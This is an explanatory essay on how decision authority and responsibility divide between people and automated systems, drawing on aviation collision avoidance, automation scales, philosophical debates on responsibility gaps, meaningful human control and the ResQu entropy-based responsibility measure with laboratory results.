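# Who decides and who answers when operational authority moves from human operators to automated systems

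## How automation divides a task between a person and a machine

Automation means giving a machine all or part of a task that a person used to do. In aviation, road and rail transport, medicine and industrial control, machines first took over physical work and later began to take over judgement as well. Equipment that once only held an altitude, for example, now also chooses it. Automating judgement transfers decision authority, the recognised power to choose an action and carry it out. It does not necessarily transfer the duty to answer for the result, because laws, licences and employment contracts assign that duty separately. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have written about the mismatch that can result.

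The sources do not share a vocabulary, and the word "operator" causes the most confusion. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook on collision avoidance from Europe's air traffic organisation, uses "aircraft operators" for airlines. In the UK CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a guidance note from the British aviation regulator, "the operator" is the company that should specify climb and descent procedures for its pilots. Engineering research mostly uses the word for the person at the controls, so the two meanings need separate names. A frontline operator is a person who runs or supervises the system during work, such as a pilot, driver, controller or clinician. An operating organisation is the company or public body that puts the system to use and employs or directs the frontline operators.

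### Two aircraft on converging courses

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level on courses that will cross in about ten minutes. An air traffic controller with only a radar picture to help notices the pair, works out that they will pass too close, decides on a remedy and radios one of the pilots to turn or change level. A pilot who thinks the instruction is unsafe can refuse it, and the controller can withdraw it. After noticing the pair, the controller has the rest of the ten minutes to act.

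The short-term conflict alert is a ground-based program that follows aircraft tracks and warns the controller on screen when two aircraft are about to lose their required spacing. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that develops air traffic technology, puts the warning time at up to two minutes and expects the controller to assess the situation immediately and act. The warning can come much later when an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly. The program now does the watching and some of the analysis, but EUROCONTROL points out that the alert contains no advice, so the controller still has to find a solution and get it to the pilot.

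In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues used data from a 2012 experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center to study what happens when the machine does more of the task. Controllers worked simulated high-altitude airspace around Cleveland under four conditions, from roughly present-day practice to almost full automation. The experiment had only five radar positions, so it is more useful for describing precisely who did what than as a source of statistics. In one condition the software suggested solutions, but nothing reached the aircraft until the controller acted. A controller could ask for a new route to resolve a conflict, typically one less than eight minutes away, and then send the route to the aircraft by data link, change it first, or leave it unused. For conflicts less than three minutes away, a second program displayed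 suggested headings.

In the most automated condition, the software detected conflicts and sent out solutions within set limits, and referred only exceptions to the controller. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine acts and a person monitors it and intervenes if needed. The controller could veto the software's actions by switching the automation off for a chosen aircraft. But the software did not pause for a set time to allow a veto, so the controller had to notice in time that it was about to do something unwelcome. The researchers had doubled the traffic, from a nominal 18 aircraft per sector to 36, because they feared that the participants would otherwise have too little to do.

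In the last minute before a possible collision, the airborne collision avoidance system, which pilots know as TCAS, gathers the information and chooses the manoeuvre, and the pilot carries it out. The system works independently of the ground. The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) puts the traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to the other aircraft, at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point of approach, and the resolution advisory, which gives a vertical manoeuvre to avoid a collision, at 15 to 35 seconds before it. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin*, only a resolution advisory authorises the pilot to depart from the controller's clearance. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the pilot must follow the advisory at once, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

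On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot also flies the manoeuvre. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* attributes this link between the collision avoidance system and the autopilot to pilots often failing to respond to advisories exactly as the system's logic assumed. The aircraft begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, while the pilot checks the vertical speed. This is as close as the example comes to a machine that acts alone. The pilot can still take over by hand, but has half a minute at best, and EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can judge in real time whether an advisory was necessary.

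### Scales of automation

Engineers have put such steps on a scale since *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The levels, as later writers usually quote them, are roughly as follows.

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
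3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program selects that.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

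The important step for responsibility is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the machine acts only if the controller approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the controller objects, so a controller who is busy with something else permits the action by default.

The resolution advisory fits this scale badly. Its equipment alone would put it at level 4, since the machine suggests one manoeuvre and a person flies it. But decision authority comes from rules as much as from hardware, and regulators have in effect moved the system far up the scale by giving the pilot no general right to decline.

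In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed another weakness of the single scale by dividing a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In this model, the short-term conflict alert automates much of the acquiring and analysing, but not the choosing or carrying out. The resolution advisory automates everything except carrying out the action, and the Airbus link automates that too.

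The scales used in industry combine the four functions into a single ranking, and each scale has a level at which the person stops making the decisions. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece by human-automation researchers, lists the six levels in J3016, the road-vehicle standard of the engineering body SAE International. Railways have grades of automation. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has graded AI systems, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* grades the role left to the controller.

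| Scale | Steps | Where the person stops deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Road: SAE J3016 | 0 none; 1 driver assistance; 2 partial; 3 conditional; 4 high; 5 full | Level 3. At level 2 the driver supervises constantly; at level 3 the system does all the driving while engaged, and the driver takes over on request |
| Rail: grades of automation | 0 driving on sight; 1 manual with automatic protection; 2 semi-automatic; 3 driverless with an attendant; 4 unattended | Grade 3. At grade 2 the machine accelerates and brakes, but a driver in the cab watches the line |
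| Aviation: EASA | 1A and 1B assistance; 2A cooperation; 2B collaboration; 3A and 3B advanced automation | Level 3A. Person and machine already share decisions at 2B |
| Aviation: SESAR | 0 low automation; then the controller as 1 enhanced decision-maker, 2 director, 3 supervisor, 4 safeguarder | Level 3. The director has the final say; the supervisor hands whole tasks to the machine and can override it |

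The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants European air traffic management to operate at automation level 2 by 2035 and, in some phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045. If the plan holds, operational authority in those phases will move from controllers to automated systems between 2035 and 2045.

Scales of automation show who is supposed to make a decision, but they are poor evidence that the person can do the job that remains. Manufacturers assign an SAE level according to what they designed a feature to do, without having to measure anything. *Unsafe At Any Level* calls the whole approach a design error. It argues that at level 2, engineers automate what they can and leave the driver the rest, chiefly long stretches of watching, which people do badly. Sheridan has explained that the original scale was never meant as a recipe for design. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic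 simulator studies of industrial process control, report that models of this kind have been of little use in predicting how people perform.

### Four meanings of responsibility

The SESAR roadmap describes a future in which humans and automation "share responsibility" for safety. Whether that is possible depends on what "responsibility" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this field.

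Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a job, fixed before anything happens. For example, under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot-in-command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, explicitly including manoeuvres based on the machine's advisories.

Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution affected the outcome. A captain who lets the linked autopilot fly the advisory has contributed almost nothing to the climb, whether it goes well or badly.

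Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which usually depends on what that person knew and could have done. An air traffic controller who sees a conflict alert but finishes a private conversation before acting deserves blame, while a controller in the same job whose alert arrives after the two aircraft have begun to avoid each other does not.

Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline owes compensation, up to a set amount, to passengers injured in an accident on board an international flight, even if the airline did nothing wrong. A passenger thrown from their seat by an abrupt avoidance manoeuvre may therefore have a claim even if the pilots made no mistakes.

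Automation can share causal responsibility for an outcome, and it can take over the tasks that used to make up a role. But courts do not hold a collision-avoidance computer liable. If sharing responsibility with automation reduces the controller's liability, the law has to assign liability for the machine's part to some other person or organisation.

### The consistency rule and the accountability gap

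In 2002 David Woods and Richard Cook, and also Sidney Dekker, described the bind between authority and responsibility. Ten years later, human-factors researchers working on highly automated cars added ability as a third term and derived a rule for designers from how the three relate.

Ability, in their sense, includes skill and the resources, such as time, to perceive a situation, select a suitable action and perform it. Authority is what the designer or the rules allow someone to do, including any power to change who is in control. A person or machine can easily have one without the other. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models to help keep online services running. They graded each system on what it had done under evaluation, rather than on what its builders hoped it might eventually do. Fourteen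 advise engineers, six may investigate a fault but change nothing, and only two may alter the service, both within tight limits.

The consistency rule applies to each party separately. The share of control for which a party is responsible should be no larger than the share over which it has authority, and that share should be no larger than what it has the ability to handle:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

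The collision-avoidance rules work well for the controller because they end the controller's authority and responsibility at roughly the same time. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or the pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the traffic that the manoeuvre affects. After the report, the controller may not redirect the aircraft either. The timing is flawed, however, because a busy crew may manoeuvre before it reports, and a controller who does not yet know about the advisory may issue an instruction that contradicts it.

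The captain can meet a duty to follow the advisory promptly. But if the captain must also answer for whether the aircraft miss each other, the duty exceeds the captain's authority, which covers little more than compliance, and the captain's ability, which is severely limited by having only 15 to 35 seconds.

Even limited automation can breach the rule. A controller who receives a conflict alert too late has full authority and responsibility but no time to act. The driver of a level 2 car is in a similar position. *Unsafe At Any Level* compares it to joining a two-person team in which only the partner has the instructions, the partner may drop out without notice, and any failure is entirely the newcomer's fault.

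The rule is advice to designers and has no legal force, and the "shares" in it have no agreed unit. It also limits each party's responsibility without guaranteeing that the parties' shares add up to the whole. If a machine performs 80 per cent of a control task and the frontline operator has authority and ability over the other 20 per cent, the rule limits the operator's responsibility to 20 per cent. The machine cannot answer for its 80 per cent, so the developer that designed it or the operating organisation that deployed it must do so. If neither does, harm can occur that nobody answers for, which is one form of accountability gap.

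In the other form, an employer, a court or the public holds the nearest person responsible, even though that person lacked the power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Attempts to close the gap between responsibility and authority can open one between authority and ability. A developer who wants to avoid being accused of leaving nobody in charge can add an override button and point to the frontline operator, who now has authority over the whole task. The operator then has formal authority to match their responsibility, but no more time or information for using the button. Under the consistency rule, operators can't be held responsible on the basis of authority they are unable to exercise.

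## Arguments over whether automation leaves no one responsible

The consistency rule protects people from having to answer for what they cannot affect. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) made the more radical claim that when a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for what it does. Philosophers have since called this a responsibility gap, and they still disagree about whether it exists.

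### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, which come with a manual, written or implied, that describes what they will do in normal use. Whoever uses the machine can rely on that description and so accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the responsibility is its maker's.

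Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias's example is a set of office lifts whose software adapts to the building's traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software should learn to leave idle lifts there, and it should stop doing so when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even when it works normally. Suppose one of them strands an executive for half an hour and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The argument that nobody is to blame is roughly as follows.

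1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The developer of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions, because the machine goes on changing after delivery.
3. The users cannot do so either, because the machine has information they lack or works too fast for them to supervise.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for those actions.

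Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, and concludes that both morality and the law need a new way to deal with the gap.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise about users is most convincing for frontline operators. Matthias gives the case of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. A clinic with an expert to check every result would not need the program. Pilots who receive a resolution advisory are in much the same position, even though collision avoidance systems do not learn on the job. But "users" also includes the operating organisation, which chose the machine, decided where to use it and how to staff it, and had far more time to think than the person at the controls.

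The premise about developers is weaker. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to a military version of the argument, points out that programmers control when and how a system learns, and can predict its general behaviour even if they cannot predict each action. They can also switch off learning before release, so that the system stays as the developer tested it, though it may still be hard to understand.

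Matthias dismissed statistical prediction in a footnote, arguing that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no error. That is true, but someone can be blamed for a failure without having been able to predict that particular one. A haulage company that sends out fifty lorries with worn brakes cannot predict which will crash, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

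Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, turns this thought into an argument that keeps Matthias's first premise. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give the order and does not occur if they don't. In one example, a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone wrongly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not control that outcome, since in similar situations the drone might have bombed someone else or no one. But the commander did control a broader outcome, in which the drone is in the air and may or may not bomb someone, and so controlled the risk.

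Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is still obviously responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the killer ensures a death, while the commander only makes one possible. Controlling whether any target is bombed amounts to little more than controlling the launch. That control seems enough to require the commander to justify the launch. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends, as Himmelreich accepts, on matters such as the evidence available at the time and the duties of the role.

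The argument also assumes the commander could have chosen not to deploy the drone. In most workplaces, the employer makes that choice for the nurse or controller who has to use the system.

Matthias partly concedes that a developer who knowingly releases an unpredictable system has accepted the risk. The lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but Matthias distinguishes this from responsibility for the particular failure, and adds that there may be no safer kind of lift. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take a stricter view. They hold that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

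The designers of the cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return, so they foresaw and chose to permit the harm to patients who get false alarms. If they escape blame, it is because the trade was reasonable and they were open about it, not because they were ignorant of the harm. This suggests that a developer that knowingly releases an unpredictable system has accepted responsibility for the kinds of failure it could expect, and has to show that the risk was worth taking. Matthias's gap would then cover only the kinds of failure that nobody could have expected.

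Other critics dispute the first premise, because people are sometimes to blame for things they could not control at the time. A driver too drunk to steer is to blame for a crash because of the earlier decision to drive. People can likewise be to blame for what a machine does because they decided to release or buy it.

### How an incomplete specification leaves a victim without compensation

Unexpected failures often begin in the specification, the document that sets out what engineers should build. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, traces such failures from the specification to the courtroom and identifies three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. The responsibility gap arises when nobody had enough control and knowledge to be fairly blamed. The liability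 gap arises when an injured person cannot get compensation from anyone.

All three arise because the environment is too varied to describe in full, the system is too complex to predict, and it now makes decisions that people used to make with judgement they never had to write down.

One of their examples is AI Clinician, a program that advises intensive-care doctors on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to cure the patient, but the specification is much narrower. The program uses 48 variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, and favours treatment likely to move the patient to a better-scoring state. It doesn't use the patient's history or anything missing from the electronic record. As a result, it may recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient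 already has too much fluid.

If a doctor follows a program's recommendation and the patient is harmed, the grounds for blaming the designers are weak, because they did not want this result and may not have foreseen it. The doctor had the final say, but busy doctors may come to rely on the program, and a doctor who works out every answer independently gets little use from it. If following the advice was reasonable, it is hard to blame the doctor either, so the semantic gap has produced a responsibility gap.

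The liability gap follows from the way English law treats employers. A hospital must normally pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. A program is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. If the doctor was not negligent either, the hospital is not liable on this basis, and the patient has to show that the hospital or the developer was at fault, or that the product was defective. That is difficult when the harm came from a situation that nobody had specified, and a patient who cannot show it bears the loss.

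None of these steps is inevitable. Designers who know that the program cannot see bedside signs can foresee such errors, warn doctors about them and restrict the program's use. Burton and colleagues suggest that designers, legal experts and people who know the work should settle borderline cases before release. They might ask whether an automated car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, then revise their principles and verdicts until they are consistent. This method, called reflective equilibrium, comes from the philosopher John Rawls. It gives designers more control over what they release, but Burton and colleagues admit that it does not address responsibility for what happens after the design stage.

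### The case that someone already answers

Many philosophers think that Matthias's conclusion was wrong. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that the gap does not exist, and so rejects both the pessimists who want to stop the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, as it has adapted to other changes.

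The sceptics' best evidence comes from large organisations, where responsibility already extends to the acts of others. An airline answers for a mechanic's mistake even when no director was present. The US Army, in a passage that Himmelreich quotes, holds commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", even though soldiers can be at least as unpredictable as software. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* makes the same point about the law, which has long had doctrines for people who direct the acts of others. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible by ruling out the developer and the user, but this follows only if nobody else could be responsible, and an employer or a regulator may be.

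People can also take on responsibility in advance, by accepting a role. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, builds on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would still be appalling if the driver dismissed it as bad luck. Kiener argues that this is because people must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, as all drivers do. Answering for a harm means explaining what one did and why, and acknowledging one's part to the people who suffered. It does not require fault or have to end in blame or payment.

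With automation, many people may meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash that follows. Kiener holds that both must answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. If the testers, safety consultants and regulators are included, far too many people are responsible, rather than no one, and the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice.

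This is a good answer to Matthias, but it offers frontline operators little reassurance. Kiener's conditions depend on causing harm and having a duty to guard against it, and a supervisor who had no realistic chance to intervene may still meet both. Kiener separates answering for harm from being blamed for it, but an employer looking for someone to hold responsible may not make that distinction.

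Other writers suspect that the two sides are talking about different things. Himmelreich and Köhler treat the dispute as a question of which concept of responsibility people should use. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist and argues that some are welcome because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices.

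Holding organisations responsible works best for financial compensation. A hospital can compensate a patient even if no one there knows why the program recommended the dose, and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, makes this easier. But people who have suffered harm often also want an explanation or an apology. Blog of the APA (2023) gives the example of a person whose application is decided by a computer system. The applicant could have asked a human financial adviser for reasons and held the adviser to account for a wrong decision. The system responds only to the inputs it was built to process, and even specialists may be unable to explain what it did.

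Kiener would reply that an answer need not be technical. Someone who says "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control" has given one. That may be enough as an acknowledgement, but it does not tell a family whether the same thing will happen to someone else. An organisation can tell them that only if it still employs people who understand the system, or can make its supplier explain it.

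### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci keep blame apart from explanation, and distinguish four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | An automated vehicle crashes, and its driver, the carmaker and the software supplier each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's decisions to other people | A doctor who uses diagnostic software cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis |
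| Public accountability | The ability of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare agency uses a contractor's software, and the contractor cannot or will not explain its mistakes |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | A soldier knows the legal limits on using a new weapon but lacks the training to keep within them, or gives in to pressure from superiors |

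Active responsibility is close to role responsibility, while the other three concern what people owe after something has gone wrong. In practice, a problem can also arise with one kind of responsibility and not another. For example, the doctor in the table may be unable to explain a diagnosis even though it was correct and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

Responsibility gaps can arise even when the machines do not learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to what political scientists call the problem of many hands, in which many small contributions within a large bureaucracy can add up to a harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. Automation increases the number of people who contribute. In the welfare example, caseworkers used to have some discretion over each claim. Much of that discretion has passed to the programmers who turn the legislation into software, and citizens never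 meet them.

The two philosophers use this scheme to criticise three common positions. One is what they call "fatalism", Matthias's view that the gap is new and that nobody can close it. They object that this view is limited to culpability, and that bureaucracies had culpability gaps long before learning machines existed.

"Deflationism" holds that the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. Its most careful defenders, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society accepts this. They would accept such failures from AI systems too, provided the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for such systems, so the comparison with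 bridges is circular. They also worry that "technically feasible" lets engineers set the standard. Courts used to let doctors define medical negligence, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased towards the profession.

"Solutionism" is the belief that one new tool will fix everything. The technical version relies on software that can explain its outputs, but an explanation that a few experts can extract months after an accident does not help the person who had to act at the time. The legal version relies on new rules about who pays. These rules do not address dangerous practices that have not yet caused provable harm, and a rich company may treat compensation as a cost of doing business.

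The criticism of deflationism seems to me the least conclusive of these arguments, judged on its own terms. It shows that the standard of care for automated systems is unsettled, but standards for bridges were presumably unsettled once too.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine if it responds reliably to the person's inputs. Meaningful human control is a different standard, with two conditions.

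- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. "The system" here includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine, so a person may supply a response that the machine lacks.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use knows well enough what it can and cannot do, understands that they may have to answer for it, and has the capacity to live up to that role.

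The conditions do not require anyone to operate the controls. A driverless shuttle in its own lane, with clear signs and few surprises, might satisfy them without human supervision, while a car with a person at the wheel might not.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the fatal crash of a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads in Arizona in 2018. An employee, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to brake if the software made a mistake. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian in the road at night.

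Everyone involved has a reason to want the car to stop, but the software does not respond to that reason because it has not recognised the pedestrian. Tracking applies to the car and the driver together, however, and a driver who could be relied on to brake would make up for the software's failure. The company has therefore nominally satisfied the tracking condition by putting someone in the seat.

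The tracing condition fails, at least for the driver. The driver knows that the software can make mistakes and knows what the job is, but may not be able to do it, because it requires watching a car drive itself correctly for hours and then reacting within a second or two. If people cannot do this reliably, blaming the driver is scapegoating. The tracking condition then fails as well, because nobody supplies the response that the software lacks. But if the driver could have braked in time and was looking at a phone, some blame is fair, because the driver had the capacity and did not use it.

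But tracing needs only one suitable person, who does not have to be in the car. A manager who knew the software's limits had months to add a second employee or choose quieter roads. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assign some initial blame to Uber, for testing features on public roads before they were safe, and to the Arizona authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies. They think both also owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

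They also describe a case in which nobody qualifies, because the managers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while the drivers are motivated but lack the skill. They count this as a culpability gap, which is strange because not caring about safety is normally a ground for blame. If the managers could have prevented the crash and did not bother, it is fair to hold them responsible.

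The conditions do not specify how much knowledge is "sufficient" or how much "capacity" is required, and whether the safety driver is responsible depends on facts about human attention that no definition supplies. Philosophers can establish that it is unfair to blame a driver who had no real chance to brake, but finding out how many drivers are in that position, and how often a manager knew it, requires studying drivers and companies.

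## Measuring how much the human operator contributes

Causal responsibility, a person's own contribution to an outcome, is the easiest of the four meanings of responsibility to quantify. Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a formula for measuring it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The score runs from 0, when the machine's output completely determines the action, to 1, when it does not affect the action at all. Their main example is a weapon that detects and classifies targets, since governments usually answer concerns about such weapons by promising that a person will stay involved. The formula applies equally to a nurse using a patient monitor or a worker in a factory control room.

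The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed an older measure for events that have already happened. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's choices, that would make that person's choice decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before a given voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is one sixth. Douer and Meyer object that the measure requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. A designer deciding what to leave to the frontline operator needs an average over all the cases the system will handle.

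### Responsibility as leftover uncertainty

ResQu borrows the idea of entropy from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none. For an action X that can take several values x, each with probability p(x), the entropy is

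H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Y. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If Y is the machine's output and X is the person's action, and the person has the final say, the score is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The denominator is how hard it is to guess what the person will do. The numerator is how hard that guess still is for someone who has seen the machine's output. In the general version, X becomes the action the whole system carries out, and Y becomes everything the machine has sensed, inferred and selected.

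Suppose a machine raises an alarm in half of all cases, and a worker goes along with it 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an alarm. An outsider who cannot see the alarm has an even chance of guessing what the worker will do, so H(X) is 1 bit. An outsider who can see it will guess right nine times in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The worker therefore scores 0.47. If the worker agrees with the machine 99 per cent of the time, the score falls to 0.08.

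A worker who disagrees with the machine in one case out of ten scores about 0.47, so the score is different from the rate of disagreement. It is also an average over many cases, so it is no reason for a court to make the worker pay 47 per cent of the damages in any particular one.

### High scores without good judgement

The main objection to the formula is that it measures how independent the person is of the machine, whether that independence comes from knowledge, stubbornness or chance. If the worker ignores the machine and tosses a coin, knowing the machine's output doesn't help an outsider guess the worker's action, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the worker scores 1. An expert who rightly ignores a useless machine also scores 1.

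This is defensible as a measure of causal responsibility, because a worker who decides by tossing a coin does determine whether the production line stops. But Douer and Meyer also want the score to show how meaningful a person's involvement is, because they assume that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility. Even if that is true, causal responsibility is only one requirement among others. A score near zero would then be a warning sign, but a high score would not show that anyone is in proper control.

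Low scores can also be misleading. If a doctor and a program examine the same scans independently and are both always right, they always agree. The program's answer then removes all uncertainty about the doctor's, so the doctor scores zero. Yet the patients would get the same diagnoses without the program. The formula counts only the person's unique contribution and assigns any contribution they share to the machine.

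A pilot who follows every resolution advisory because the rules require it scores zero, and so does a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it. Most people would judge the two very differently. The model can help to separate them by calculating two scores, one for an ideally rational person with the same information and one for the real person, based on what they actually did. If the ideal score is high and the real one is close to zero, the person could have contributed but didn't. If both are close to zero, there was little to contribute.

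### When the machine is better than the person

To calculate the ideal score, Douer and Meyer treat the person and the machine as two detectors that distinguish signals, such as real targets, from noise. Each receives a different, imperfect measurement of the same object. Detection ability (d′) is the distance between the average measurement for signals and the average for noise, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 correctly classifies 69 per cent of signals and 69 per cent of noise, and one with a d′ of 2.3 correctly classifies 87 per cent of each. The ideal person knows how accurate both detectors are, and needs less evidence to act when the machine has reported a signal and more when it has not.

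In the weapon example, one object in five is a real target and the person has the final say on every shot. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, the person's score is below 0.2, and when it is more than three times the person's, the score is close to zero. When the person's d′ is three times the machine's, the score is almost 1. When the two have equal d′, the person scores between 0.4 and 0.6 if both are accurate and between 0.6 and 0.8 if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little useful information.

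A person can therefore have full authority and still contribute almost nothing. In the extreme case, which Douer and Meyer take from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, someone in a closed room presses a button to authorise a shot whenever a light comes on. That person approves every shot but has no information other than the light.

An important exception is when the machine's designers have different priorities from the person using it, for example if they mind false alarms much less. A rational person then relies less on the machine, even if it is the better detector. When the machine is three times better but the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the person's score rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

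The model also gives the same score whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless the person objects, which is the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The scores are the same because the model assumes an ideal person who examines every case and has unlimited time to do so. Real people respond to how an organisation describes their role. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to account for this and tested it on 400 participants. People contributed less to the outcome when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine only gave advice.

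### Two tests in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the original model predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A square on the screen turned red if the machine classified the item as defective and green if intact.

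Four items in ten were defective. Participants gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. The researchers varied how much the heights overlapped so that half of the participants had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Everyone judged 100 items with a machine whose d′ was 1 and 100 with one whose d′ was 2.3. The first 50 items with each machine were mainly for practice.

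The second experiment had 30 students, all with a d′ of 1, and two machines with a d′ of 2.3. One machine weighted the two kinds of error as the participants' payoffs did. The researchers set the other to miss almost no defective items, so it caught 99.6 per cent of them but also flagged 65 per cent of intact ones.

| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
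| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, set to miss almost nothing | 0.73 | 0.85 |

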